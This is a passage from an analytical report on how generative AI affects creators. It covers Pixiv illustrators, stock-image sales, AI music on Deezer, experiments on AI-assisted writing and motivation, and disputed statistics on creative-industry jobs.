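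If fans had posted 1,000 illustrations of a game each month and AI newcomers then added 500 more, the index would be 0.5. Based on the slopes that Kim and colleagues report, illustrations from a franchise at 0.5 would lose about 45 percent more of their bookmarks than those from a franchise at zero, and its illustrators would cut uploads by a further 7 percent. *Genshin Impact* had one of the highest index values, while *Jujutsu Kaisen* and *Detective Conan* had almost no AI pictures.

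The bookmark result is very strong. The upload result is weaker, since chance alone would produce a slope that steep about one time in thirteen. Together they count against the idea that the news simply scared illustrators off, since fear of AI would presumably have put off people who draw Detective Conan as much as people who draw Genshin Impact.

Illustrators responded by moving away from subjects common in AI pictures. Among those with the most exposure, tags common in AI pictures (a tag is a label such as "school uniform" or "black hair") had made up about 20 percent of the tags they used, and this share fell by two or three percentage points. They also spread their work over slightly more franchises, with about one illustrator in seventeen taking up an extra one in a typical month. Somebody who had drawn only Pokémon might add Naruto, so that AI pictures were less likely to overrun everything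 she drew. These shifts are small, but they are a loss of control, because illustrators are choosing their subjects partly to avoid AI pictures.

The study follows illustrators for only six months after the launch and has no data on whether they posted elsewhere or what they earned. Its comparison with comics may overstate the loss, if some viewers left the flooded illustration pages for comics, or understate it, because there were a few AI comics too. Newer generators are much better at keeping a character consistent, so comic artists have probably lost some of their protection since then.

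### A marketplace for stock images

Pixiv's viewers mostly pay nothing. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a paid market, one of the largest websites for stock images, which are ready-made pictures that companies and journalists license. Customers buy a monthly subscription with an allowance of pictures, every picture costs the same, and the artist gets a third of the price. On a $30 plan for ten pictures, the artist earns $1 per picture.

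In December 2022 the website announced that it would admit AI images, provided sellers labelled them, and it put the policy into practice six months later. It kept them out of pictures that show real brands, for fear of copyright trouble. This gave the researchers their comparison group. They treated each narrow search term as a small market, so "tennis ball" was open to AI and "Starbucks" was not, and followed 1,841 of these markets with about 3.3 million images. Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, has since revised the estimates:

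| Change relative to markets closed to AI | 2025 draft | 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Active artists | +89% | +47% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Artists working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| Sales of all new images | +48% | +82% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

(Some accounts of the 2025 draft give smaller increases, such as 78 percent more images, because they treat the regression coefficients as percentages. A coefficient of 0.786 means a rise of e^0.786 − 1, or 119 percent.)

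More people sold pictures, and customers licensed more of them. For every 1,000 new pictures customers would have licensed without AI, the revised estimates imply that they licensed 1,820, of which people working without AI made 720. The website gained, and so did anyone who wanted a picture that nobody had taken before. Customers may not have spent 82 percent more, since those with a monthly allowance can download more pictures without paying more.

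The 28 percent drop in sales almost exactly matches the 29 percent of artists who stopped. If 100 artists made 100 sales before and 71 artists make 72 now, the average artist who stayed sells as much as before, and those who left bear nearly the whole loss. The true picture is surely more complicated, because an artist who switched to AI counts among those who left but may be selling more than ever.

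Goldberg and Lam also found that the average quality of images made without AI rose slightly, which suggests that weaker sellers were leaving. They measured quality by how likely a picture was to sell, based on sales before AI. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg told Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*. Asked about the people squeezed out, he said he wasn't sure that it was a bad thing. It probably isn't bad for customers, but the sellers who leave lose a sideline and perhaps a reason to go out and take pictures.

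Some contributors left before they had any AI images to compete with. Uploads of images made without AI fell by about 14 percent in the six months between the announcement and the new policy. Part of the effect on this website therefore looks like discouragement or protest, which was not the main explanation on Pixiv.

The two versions of the study differ on variety. The 2025 draft emphasised that AI images increased it, while the 2026 revision stresses that they cluster together, which may limit their value to customers. Both can be true because of how the draft measured variety. It represented each picture as a point in a space where similar pictures lie close together, then measured how widely the points spread around the market's old average. AI pictures tended to form one dense cluster away from the existing ones, which raises the spread even if they all look alike. A thousand pictures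 of the same floating tennis ball would count as more variety, though they would give customers only one new choice. Meanwhile, artists working without AI moved into niches, much as the illustrators on Pixiv did.

Uploads made without AI fell by 17 percent in markets for pictures of people, compared with 23 percent elsewhere, even though AI images entered those markets faster. Sellers need a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, which Goldberg and Lam think helped photographers set their work apart.

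Buyers don't accept AI work on every platform. Fortune (2026) reported that customers of CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, turned away from its AI offerings. Its chief executive said that buyers wanted high quality and so preferred models made by people, "at least at this point".

### Artists who took up AI

The Pixiv and stock-image studies mostly show how AI affected people who didn't use it. *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art* (Zhou and Lee, 2024) is the best-known early study of those who did, and covers more than 4 million artworks by over 50,000 users of an art platform. Artists who adopted a text-to-image tool doubled their output in the first month and then settled at about 25 percent above their old rate, according to Boston University's *Generative AI, Human Creativity and Art* (2024). Viewers' ratings of their work rose by up to 50 percent over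 time. The most original pictures became more original, but the average picture became less original.

In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) followed 31,076 creators from August 2021 to December 2023 and compared those who adopted AI with similar creators who did not. To separate the artist's idea from the software's drawing, they described the subject of each picture in words and mapped the descriptions as points. The pictures on the outer edge of the map had the subjects least like anyone else's.

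AI users made more highly novel pictures than other artists did, but these were a smaller share of their output. For example, an artist who used to make twenty pictures a month, two of them really new, might now make forty, three of them really new, which lowers her rate from 10 percent to 7.5. Her best work would look better, but anyone who scrolled through all of it would see more filler. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that artists and software together were more inventive than the extra volume would explain.

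New ideas also came from more people. Before AI, the top tenth of the artists who later adopted it made nearly 35 percent of the most novel pictures. By late 2023 their share had fallen to about 23 percent, while the top tenth's share among artists who never adopted AI stayed above 30. This is some of the best evidence for the promise that AI gives people the means to create, because it covers people's ideas as well as their output. The obvious weakness is that these artists chose to adopt AI. The researchers matched them with others who had similar records, but keen experimenters may have been about to branch out anyway.

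### Songs on Suno and Deezer

Music has the largest gap between how much people make and how much anyone hears. Kim and colleagues mention in passing that Suno has about 25 million users. Suno's users mostly create for fun, according to Shulman, but some upload their tracks to streaming services in the hope of earning royalties.

Deezer, a French streaming service, runs software that recognises the output of Suno, Udio and similar tools. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026) reports the company's October figures of nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks received a day, more than half of everything it receives on peak days. *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour sont générés* (Belfiore, 2026) reported in July that such tracks had passed half of daily submissions for the first time, and that Deezer planned to delete those that were linked to fraud or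 that nobody had played for months.

Deezer identified more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Even if all of them had come from Suno, that would be fewer than two per Suno user in twenty months. Most songs people make with Suno therefore probably never reach a streaming service, and a small number of people must account for most of those that do.

People rarely play AI tracks on Deezer. The tracks get between 1 and 3 percent of the service's streams, and Deezer found that up to 85 percent of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Fraudsters usually upload many songs and have bots play them, which takes money from the royalties that a service divides among musicians. If the 85 percent still holds, people playing AI tracks account for only about two to five of every 1,000 streams on Deezer.

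AI tracks can reduce musicians' pay. Suppose a service divides €1 million by share of streams, and AI tracks have 3 percent. If the service doesn't check for fraud, the uploaders of those tracks collect €30,000 that would have gone to other musicians. If it excludes fraudulent streams, they collect less than €5,000. Deezer excludes them. It also sells its detection software to other companies, so it has a reason to present the problem as serious and solvable.

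The share of streams is low partly because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. A service that recommended them would presumably get them more listeners. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel 2026), which Deezer commissioned, offers a hint of this. It reports that 74 percent of people who stream music thought they had no fully AI-generated songs in their playlists. But when Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who had joined in October from other streaming services, about 57 percent had at least one, which they had apparently picked up without noticing. One song in a library of several hundred is consistent with a share of 1 to 3 percent. The finding does suggest that listeners won't reject AI music by ear, and in a blind test for the 2025 survey, 97 percent of people couldn't tell it from human-made music.

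### Forecasts of lost income

The most quoted forecast for musicians comes from CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, and the consultancy PMP Strategy. According to Deezer's summary, nearly 25 percent of creators' revenue is at risk by 2028, which could amount to €4 billion. Deezer took part in the study, and CISAC's members depend on royalties, so neither had much reason to choose a low number. Revenue "at risk" will also not necessarily be lost.

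For creators to lose the full 25 percent of their income, AI music would have to replace about a quarter of the work people now pay them for. If streaming were their only income and every stream paid the same, AI tracks would need a quarter of all streams by 2028. Their share on Deezer would have to grow 8- to 25-fold in two years, and much more if fraudulent plays don't count. On this evidence, the forecast looks far too high for streaming.

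It is more plausible for other kinds of income. Composers also earn money from music for advertisements, corporate videos and shop announcements, where the client wants pleasant music that fits and rarely cares who wrote it. Streaming counts don't include this music. The nearest comparison is stock images, which serve the same kind of client. Sales of stock images made without AI fell by 28 percent.

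CEPIC, the trade body for picture agencies, calculates that if AI displaces between 5 and 15 percent of demand for stock images, the trade will lose between $232 million and $698 million a year. The dollar figures follow entirely from the percentages, which CEPIC picked as a cautious guess. Goldberg's estimate for work made without AI, 28 percent, is about twice the top of that range. It applies only to the markets that one website opened to AI, but it is a measurement. CEPIC also cites an estimate that 21 percent of audiovisual revenue is at risk by 2028. Like CISAC's figure, this is a prediction and needs the same care.

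### More people making things, or more competition for attention

An early study of Pixiv allows a rough test of how much new audience the new pictures brought. *Understanding the Impact of AI Generated Content on Social Media* (2024) found that AI had increased the number of new artworks by 50 percent, with no matching rise in views or comments. If the same views spread over one and a half times as many pictures, each picture gets two-thirds of what it had:

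1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67, a fall of 33 percent

Kim and colleagues, with different data and a different measure, found that illustrations lost between 28.5 and 32.4 percent of their bookmarks. The two results are close enough to suggest that AI brought Pixiv many more pictures and hardly any more looking. (The match is partly luck, since one counts views and the other compares bookmarks with those on comics.)

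In the six months after the launch, about 23,000 new illustrators on Pixiv posted mainly AI work. They were about a sixth of all new illustrators, but they uploaded roughly 690,000 pictures, while the other 109,000 uploaded about 560,000. So more people did start making pictures, but the crowding came mostly from how much a few of them posted. The usual illustrator uploaded one or two pictures a month. AI newcomers averaged fifteen, and uploaded more than twenty in nearly a fifth of their months.

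Newcomers who don't use AI have kept coming too. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) sampled 250 artists with large followings on the art websites ArtStation and DeviantArt and counted uploads on a third, Danbooru. By late 2023, established artists were posting less and newer ones more. The study examined trends around the release of image generators without a comparison group, so established artists may have slowed down for other reasons. But the pattern resembles the one on Pixiv, where the busiest illustrators cut back most and the occasional ones posted more.

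The volume of AI images creates a second problem, because somebody has to sort them. When they approached half of everything on Adobe Stock, the wait for new submissions grew from a few days to sometimes more than two months, according to the stock photographer Robert Kneschke, cited in PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025). Photographers who had uploaded for years complained of sudden mass rejections, and in May 2025 Adobe introduced upload limits that depended partly on a seller's past sales. A photographer who had never used AI could therefore wait longer and sell less even if no buyer preferred an AI picture to hers.

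*But Can You Draw It Live?*, a paper from November 2026, describes the "AI duidu", a Chinese term for a wager, which people who commission digital art use to settle whether an artist secretly used AI. The paper treats the practice as a new institution. The artist has to draw in front of an audience, which takes up hours they would otherwise have spent on paid drawing.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because much of what people make with AI, like the father's bedtime story, doesn't compete with anyone's work. Problems start when people publish AI work, especially in bulk. On the stock-image website, AI pictures appeared in the same search results as everyone else's, and other artists lost more than a quarter of their sales. On Deezer, AI songs make up half the uploads on some days, but the service doesn't recommend them and few people play them. The platforms' rules probably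 explain some of this difference, but not all of it, because stock-image buyers and music listeners want different things.

Several platforms now try to limit the volume of AI-made work while still letting people make what they like. Deezer will let listeners hide AI music before the end of 2026, and Suno has limited downloads. Kim and colleagues suggest separate pages for work that people made themselves, and caps on mass uploading. Pixiv restricted large-scale AI uploads and changed how viewers can filter them in May 2023, two months after the researchers' analysis ends. Later data could show whether illustrators regained any of their lost bookmarks and whether the busiest of them started posting again.

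## Experiments on people who create with AI

Artists on Pixiv and other platforms chose whether to use AI, which makes it hard to compare users with non-users. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning who gets AI, but they have to limit the creative work to tasks that recruited participants can finish in one sitting.

### Better stories that resemble each other

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story for young readers about an adventure at sea, in the jungle or on another planet. About a third wrote alone. The others could request three-sentence story ideas from GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, with one group limited to a single idea and the other to five. They couldn't paste the ideas into their stories. Nearly nine in ten of those with access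 requested at least one idea.

Another 600 people rated the stories on nine-point scales without knowing that some writers had had help. Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1 percent (about 0.3 points) and usefulness ratings by 9 percent (about 0.45 points). Usefulness meant that a story suited its audience and could plausibly become a published book. Both gains were modest, and access to a single idea produced smaller ones.

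Most of the gain went to the less creative writers. Before the task, the writers took a quick creativity test, naming ten words as different from one another as possible. Among low scorers, five AI ideas raised the novelty of their stories by 10.7 percent and ratings of how well the stories were written by up to 26.6 percent. This put them level with the high scorers, who gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser also measured how alike the stories were, by mapping their meanings much as Goldberg and Lam mapped stock images. On a 100-point scale, stories written with one AI idea were 0.87 points closer to their group's average than unaided stories were. That is about a tenth of the 8.1-point range that the unaided stories covered. The experiment's design probably contributed to this, because every idea about the sea came from the same one-line request, which writers couldn't change. A writer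 who could tell the software about her grandfather's trawler might have got an idea that nobody else did.

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) found much the same with GPT-4o. They had 644 people, about half of them native English speakers, write metaphors for experiences such as the most boring class they had ever taken. AI ideas raised ratings of how apt and well explained the metaphors were by 3 to 4 points out of 100. They also raised ratings of novelty and surprise by about 5 points for native speakers, but not for non-native speakers. Without AI, non-native speakers wrote a more varied set of metaphors than native speakers. When both groups got AI ideas, both sets became less varied and the difference between them was no longer detectable.

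In Dong and Yakura's figures for novelty and surprise, AI ideas raised native speakers' scores by 7.5 points near the bottom of the range and 4.5 near the top, so the best metaphors improved too, but by less. The gain stopped well short of the top only among non-native speakers. Dong and Yakura's conclusion, that AI ideas improve the weakest work but not the best, is starker than these figures.

In *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026), the tasks were to write very short stories and invent scientific hypotheses, and the AI was Qwen3, a language model from 2025. Qwen3's unedited answers were rated highest and improved most on those of people working alone, but they were also the most alike. Asked why the stars might be vanishing one by one, people proposed that an artist was erasing an illusion, that aliens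 were draining the stars' energy, or that a huge cloud was passing. Qwen3 proposed a sheet of dark matter, a living sheet of something like dark matter, and a living wave of dark matter.

### How individual gain and collective sameness fit together

Suppose a school asks every parent for a bedtime story. Readers give an unaided story 5 out of 9 on average and an AI-assisted one 6. Two stories can differ by anything from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). Two unaided stories differ by 0.6 on average, two AI-assisted ones by 0.4, and an unaided and an AI-assisted one by 0.6. Nguyen and colleagues define variety as the average difference between two pieces picked at random. If *x* is the share of parents who use AI, then:

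variety = (1 − x)² × 0.6 + x² × 0.4 + 2x(1 − x) × 0.6

The three terms cover pairs in which neither parent used AI, pairs in which both did, and mixed pairs.

| Parents using AI | Average rating | Variety | Variety if mixed pairs differ by 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 5.25 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| 50% | 5.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 75% | 5.75 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| All | 6.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

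Any parent who switches to AI gets a story that is one point better, whatever the other parents do. If they all switch, the collection loses a third of its variety. The loss is small at first because two stories become more alike only if both parents used AI. Variety falls by 0.05 when the first half of the parents switch, and by another 0.15 when the second half do.

The last column assumes that AI-assisted stories are fairly different from the ones parents write alone. A few of them therefore add variety at first, but variety falls as more are added. Nguyen and colleagues found several curves that rise and then fall in this way when the AI drew on five different models and a range of invented personalities. The rise in variety that Goldberg and Lam first reported for stock images may have been the early part of such a curve.

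Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them and the group ends up worse off. The comparison holds only where someone reads many of the stories. An editor who wants twelve different stories for a book loses something if they are alike, but a girl hearing her father's story loses nothing if it resembles one told next door.

Mixing AI models may limit the sameness, but the evidence is divided. Dong and Yakura had three models each impersonate their human writers, using the writers' real ages, native languages and political views. At ordinary settings, the most varied model produced only 75 percent as much variety as people working alone. They infer that spreading users across AI companies wouldn't restore variety, but they compared the models with people one at a time. Nguyen and colleagues combined five models and, in most of their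 arrangements, got more variety than with one.

### Whether the person or the AI leads

In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, Hosanagar and Ahn (2026) varied how much control students had when writing with ChatGPT. On the first day, 285 students each wrote a 1,000-word story alone. The next day, they wrote another with ChatGPT 3.5 in one of three randomly assigned groups. In the AI-led group, ChatGPT supplied the idea, outline, draft and edits, and students could only accept or reject them. Students in the own-outline group came up with the idea and outline themselves before ChatGPT drafted the story. In the shared group, students worked with ChatGPT at every stage.

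The arrangements took about the same time, but the AI-led stories were worse. On a seven-point scale, the change in scores from students' first-day stories was 0.43 points lower in the AI-led group than in the shared group. Students who had written well on the first day did particularly badly when AI led. Similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, was 0.65 for stories written alone, 0.71 for the own-outline group, 0.74 for the shared group and 0.78 for the AI-led group.

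The AI-led stories seem to have been poor because of ChatGPT 3.5, which was already old when the study came out in November 2026. Qwen3's unedited answers beat everyone's, though a four-sentence story is a far easier test than a thousand-word one. If newer models also write good long stories unaided, the argument for keeping people in charge will have to depend on variety and on how people experience the work.

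The studies seem to disagree about which part of the work people should do themselves. Dong and Yakura advise people to supply the ideas and let AI polish them, because polishing left the metaphors as varied as before. But the AI wrote only the explanations attached to the metaphors, and their main measure compared only the metaphors. When they included the explanations, the polished answers were at least as alike as those that began with AI ideas. Nguyen and colleagues compared complete texts and found that answers varied more when AI suggested the ideas and people did the writing than the other way round. Most likely, AI makes ideas more alike when it supplies the ideas and prose more alike when it supplies the prose, and each study detected the effect it measured.

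Control also depends on which part of a piece its maker regards as their own. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of AI co-writing, cites research in which academic writers cared most about their ideas, while creative writers cared most about form and language. Having AI draft from a person's outline would therefore suit an academic better than a novelist. One of Hosanagar and Ahn's students, who had planned the story themselves, said ChatGPT's draft "just didn't have my voice".

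People can feel that an AI-generated story is more their own if the software encourages them to write a longer prompt. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reports this from an experiment in which people wrote prompts for short stories. A father who describes his daughter's fear of the cellar puts more of himself into the story than one who types only "bedtime story".

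### Enjoyment and motivation

Students in Hosanagar and Ahn's AI-led group expressed less pride in their stories than the others, and one said they were "far from proud of" the result. *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* (Mei, Brewis and colleagues, 2025) compared 225 students who did a creative writing task with or without ChatGPT. Those who used it found the task easier and produced more creative work, but they enjoyed it less and saw less value in it. ChatGPT also scored the work, including the work it had helped to write. The researchers checked its scores, but the finding on enjoyment is still more reliable than the one on creativity.

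The most widely reported study of motivation appeared in Scientific Reports in 2025. *AI can immediately boost worker productivity* (Braun, 2025) describes its four experiments, in which 3,500 people did office tasks such as writing a Facebook post or a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another without it. Their intrinsic motivation, the wish to do a task for its own sake, fell by 11 percent, and their boredom rose by 20 percent. The researchers think people lose their connection to the work when they don't feel in charge of what they produce.

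A simpler explanation would be contrast, since writing a review by hand feels worse just after a machine has written one for you. Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes a later experiment with about 270 professionals that partly separates the two explanations. Some wrote by hand, some developed their own ideas with AI, and some copied and pasted its answers. Everyone then did a second task by hand.

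People who copied from AI on the first task reported up to 29 percent more enjoyment and satisfaction than people who wrote by hand. On the second task, the copiers were 21 percent less satisfied with their work than people who had written by hand throughout. The contrast with the more pleasant first task may explain that gap, but it doesn't explain why the copiers' confidence and sense that the work was meaningful each fell by nearly 10 percent during the first task and didn't recover in the second. People who had developed their own ideas with AI showed hardly any of these losses.

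Copying raised enjoyment among these professionals, while ChatGPT lowered it among Mei and colleagues' students. The studies differ in many ways, but the tasks probably explain part of this. Most people are glad not to have to write a memo, but a student who doesn't have to write a story may miss out on the fun part. The artists who told Shao and colleagues that they wanted help with everything except the content made a similar distinction.

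People may also do less simply because they think a machine has done the work. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, showed 1,511 Americans and 2,117 Dutch people the same three slogans for a campaign about drinking more water, telling some that AI had written them and others that a professional had. At the end they invited each person to add a slogan. Roughly a quarter did, and the AI label lowered the share by 3.4 percentage points, or 13 percent.

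The result gives weak support to Gans's argument that work means less to people once a machine can do it. The effect came mainly from the Dutch sample, and the label barely changed how meaningful people found the task. Nikolova and colleagues also cite an experiment by Abel and Johnson in which an AI label made people work harder on a follow-up reading task. Their summary for Brookings notes that participants only judged slogans and never worked with an AI system.

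### Trained writers and working designers

Few of these participants did creative work for a living. Doshi and Hauser recruited ordinary members of an online panel, and say the effect on professionals could be quite different. The review *AI and jobs* describes one experiment in which extensive use of AI as a ghostwriter lowered the quality of skilled creatives' work, apparently because they stuck too closely to the AI's output.

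In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers with graduate training in creative writing and three language models imitate 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked only from instructions and material in the prompt, expert judges who didn't know which version was which preferred the human one 83 percent of the time. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI version 62 percent of the time. A group of 131 ordinary readers preferred the AI version in both rounds.

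Imitation tasks favour AI because another writer has already developed the voice. Even so, the trained writers said in interviews afterwards that preferring the AI passages had shaken their confidence in their own taste and in their idea of good writing. Ratings of the finished text would not measure this loss of confidence.

Designers are more satisfied with AI software that lets them correct its output. *GenTune* (2025) tested a tool for professional environment designers, who create the settings for games and films. It lets them change parts of a generated picture by describing the change or supplying a reference image. They rated it higher for satisfaction and support for creativity than both a version without its two main features and their usual way of working. Two studios then used it on commercial projects for three days. The people who built the tool also ran the tests, so the ratings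 may be generous, but they suggest that how much control people lose to AI depends partly on its design.

### What short tasks can't measure

Most of these tasks took under an hour, and the participants were mainly students or members of paid panels. Dong and Yakura paid writers £3.50 for about twenty minutes, however good their metaphors were. Someone who earns money by finishing such tasks has much more reason to accept the first decent suggestion than a novelist with two years to spend on a book. Feelings measured after twenty minutes also may not last. Nikolova and colleagues mention an experiment by Noy and Zhang in which access to ChatGPT raised job satisfaction, but the effect was gone two weeks later. The loss of motivation could also fade, or it could build up over months of copying, and nobody has followed people for long enough to find out.

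The results on sameness have a similar gap. Nguyen and colleagues mixed AI-aided and unaided answers in different proportions after collecting them, rather than watching AI use spread through a group. Participants therefore couldn't notice that everyone else was writing about dark matter and choose another subject. Illustrators on Pixiv did roughly that when AI pictures of their usual characters became common.

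The experiments bear on two of the four tests of creative freedom, means and control. They give good evidence that AI helps inexperienced people make things that strangers like better, and fair evidence that people feel less ownership when they only approve what it makes. They can't test the other two, time and livelihood, and none has yet included a paying client. Hosanagar and Ahn's students finished 36 percent sooner with ChatGPT, though some of that may have been practice, and the session ended when they finished. An illustrator who finishes a menu that much sooner might spend the afternoon on her comic, or she might need to fill it with another commission because the café owner now expects to pay less.

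## Employment and pay in creative occupations

Official statistics cover the livelihoods of people paid for creative work, which short experiments can't. The analysts who have studied the statistics agree that the last few years were bad for much of the creative economy, but disagree about how much AI is to blame.

Politano (2026), in *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class*, calculated that American creative industries had lost more than 200,000 jobs in four years, about 50,000 of them in the last year. He found losses this large and prolonged only around the recessions of 2001 and 2008. *Creative Disruption* (2026), a report from Otis College, an art school in Los Angeles, counted 114,000 lost jobs in California and concluded that AI was not responsible for them. Makridis (2025), in *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, found little evidence that AI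 had lowered artists' earnings. Adobe's *How AI Is redistributing creative work* (2026) reported that job adverts for creative professionals rose by 8 percent in about half a year.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politano | Jobs in US media, film and arts industries | 2022 to 2026 | Down by more than 200,000 |
| Otis College | Jobs in nine Californian industries | Late 2022 to 2025 | Down by 114,000 |
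| Makridis | Pay, jobs and hours of US artists, more exposed against less exposed | 2017 to 2024 | Pay about the same, hours up |
| Adobe | US adverts for creative professionals | September 2025 to April 2026 | Up 8 percent |

All four results could be right at once. Politano and Otis College counted jobs by industry, so when an animation studio closes, they count its accountants' and receptionists' jobs as lost creative jobs, along with its animators'. They don't count an illustrator who works for a bank. Makridis looked at occupations, whatever the industry. Adobe counted vacancies, so a company that lays off fifty designers and then advertises for twenty adds to both Politano's losses and Adobe's growth.

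The two industry counts don't match each other either. Taken at face value, they imply that more than half of the national loss was in California, but Otis College's nine industries include architecture and fashion, which Politano's analysis of media, film and the arts doesn't discuss.

Richard Florida, the urbanist who coined the term "creative class", told Fortune he wasn't sure Politano's numbers were right, but Fortune's own count is close to them. Gioino (2026), in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*, reports losses of about 120,000 jobs in film and sound recording, 40,000 in publishing and 29,000 in broadcasting and streaming. Politano's figure for publishing is higher, at more than 70,000, probably in part because Fortune's publishing figures stop in 2025.

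### When the film jobs went

Film and sound recording make up nearly half of Politano's total, so a lot depends on what happened there. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026) gives monthly job numbers for film and video production, which make it possible to check the losses against the calendar:

| Month | Jobs | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 244,800 | Just before the pandemic |
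| October 2022 | 289,100 | Peak, a month before ChatGPT |
| January 2023 | 233,400 | Two months after ChatGPT's release |
| April 2023 | 251,800 | Just before the writers' strike |
| October 2023 | 204,100 | Actors still on strike |
| February 2024 | 232,800 | Both strikes over |
| February 2026 | 185,200 | Latest figure |

The industry lost 103,900 jobs between the peak and February 2026, 55,700 of them by January 2023. ChatGPT had then been available for only about six weeks, too short a time for studios to reorganise around it, so something else caused that first drop. Some of the jobs came back in the spring. The strikes, which were partly about AI, then led to the loss of another 47,700 jobs, not all of which returned.

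Film production lost a further 47,600 jobs, or 20 percent, in the two years from February 2024, and the strikes don't explain much of that decline. AI could well have contributed, because the software had improved and studios had had time to try it. But the other causes remained, so 47,600 is better read as a rough upper limit on the number of jobs lost to AI than as an estimate of it.

Film production employment was also unusually high at its October 2022 peak, with 44,300 more jobs than just before the pandemic. A return to the pre-pandemic level would have removed that many jobs even without generative AI.

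### The other causes

Those extra jobs came from Peak TV, the period when streaming companies competed to fill their catalogues. Otis College explains that subscriptions didn't cover the cost of all those shows, so the companies cut their budgets and made far fewer.

At about the same time, the US Federal Reserve raised its main interest rate from near zero in early 2022 to above 5 percent by the middle of 2023. Suppose a series costs $10 million and brings in $13 million five years later. At 2 percent interest, that $13 million is worth $11.8 million today, so the series makes money. At 6 percent, it is worth $9.7 million, so the series loses money.

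Production was also leaving Los Angeles. Shoot days there fell 46 percent, from 36,792 in 2022 to 19,694 in 2025, although the strikes account for some of the fall in 2023. Prices in California are about 11 percent above the national average, and housing costs are more than 50 percent above it. Moving a series from Los Angeles to Atlanta lowers Otis College's job count but not Politano's, which falls only when the work goes abroad.

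In advertising, money has moved from television, radio and print to online platforms, which call for shorter and cheaper material. An advertiser who replaces one £200,000 television commercial with forty £1,000 clips employs fewer people, even if people make all forty clips. Newspapers and magazines have been cutting staff for decades. Axios (2026) reports that the wider information sector, which includes telecoms and data processing, has lost 370,000 jobs since 2022, and that many companies in the sector had hired too many people after the pandemic.

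Politano acknowledges most of these causes. He thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every digital part of the arts is losing jobs while in-person entertainment is growing. Fortune also reports growth in in-person entertainment, with about 67,000 more jobs in performing arts and spectator sports over the same four years. Wilkins (2026), in *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows*, reports job growth in museums too, though jobs with independent artists fell sharply.

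The contrast is real, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Live venues were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022, and the 67,000 includes people who work at football matches. Streaming cutbacks and social media also hurt television but not concerts. Cinemas are as in-person as theatres, yet their employment has barely changed since mid-2022 and remains well below its pre-pandemic level. Politano's better evidence comes from industries such as graphic design and broadcasting, where employment had been stable for years before it fell. Those declines didn't follow a boom like Peak TV, though broadcasters did lose advertising.

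### Otis College's case against AI

The Otis College report's first finding is that "AI isn't responsible for California's shrinking creative economy." Its economists give three statistical arguments and also interviewed more than twenty people in post-production, animation, visual effects and software.

In one analysis, employment in the quarter of creative occupations most exposed to AI, as measured by three published indexes, had grown faster than employment in the rest of the economy since 2022. Writers, artists and software developers had gained jobs, while actors and dancers, who are less exposed to AI, had lost them.

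Growth among software developers could account for most of that result. If the exposed group consisted of 100,000 developers and 10,000 illustrators, a 10 percent rise in developers and a 30 percent fall in illustrators would still leave the group over 6 percent larger. Actors, who are in the unexposed group, also lost months of work to the strikes, which makes that group look worse than it otherwise would. The report presents the growth as California's, but its methods section describes the occupational data as national.

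The second argument uses a shift-share analysis, which splits a change in employment into three parts. For example, a state with 1,000 animators might lose 12 percent of them while, nationally, total employment grows by 2 percent and animation employment falls by 6 percent.

- National effect: 2% of 1,000 = +20 jobs
- Industry effect: (−6% − 2%) of 1,000 = −80 jobs
- State effect: (−12% − (−6%)) of 1,000 = −60 jobs

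The three effects add up to the 120 jobs lost. Otis College attributes 57,000 of the 114,000 jobs lost in California's creative economy to the state effect and the rest to wider industry trends. This is good evidence that California has a problem of its own, but it isn't evidence about AI, because AI is available in every state. If AI had replaced one in twenty animators across the country, those losses would be counted in the industry effect, which the college treats as a rival explanation.

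The breakdown is also inconsistent. The report gives the largest state-specific losses as 4,500 jobs each in creative goods and among independent artists, 4,100 in fashion and 4,000 in new media. That leaves about 40,000 for the other five industries, which can't have lost more than 20,000 in total if those four losses were the largest.

For its third argument, the college compared how each Californian industry had performed with the same industry elsewhere in America, and found no link between the difference and exposure to AI. This tests whether California did worse because its expensive firms adopted AI sooner, but it again leaves out any loss that California shared with the rest of the country.

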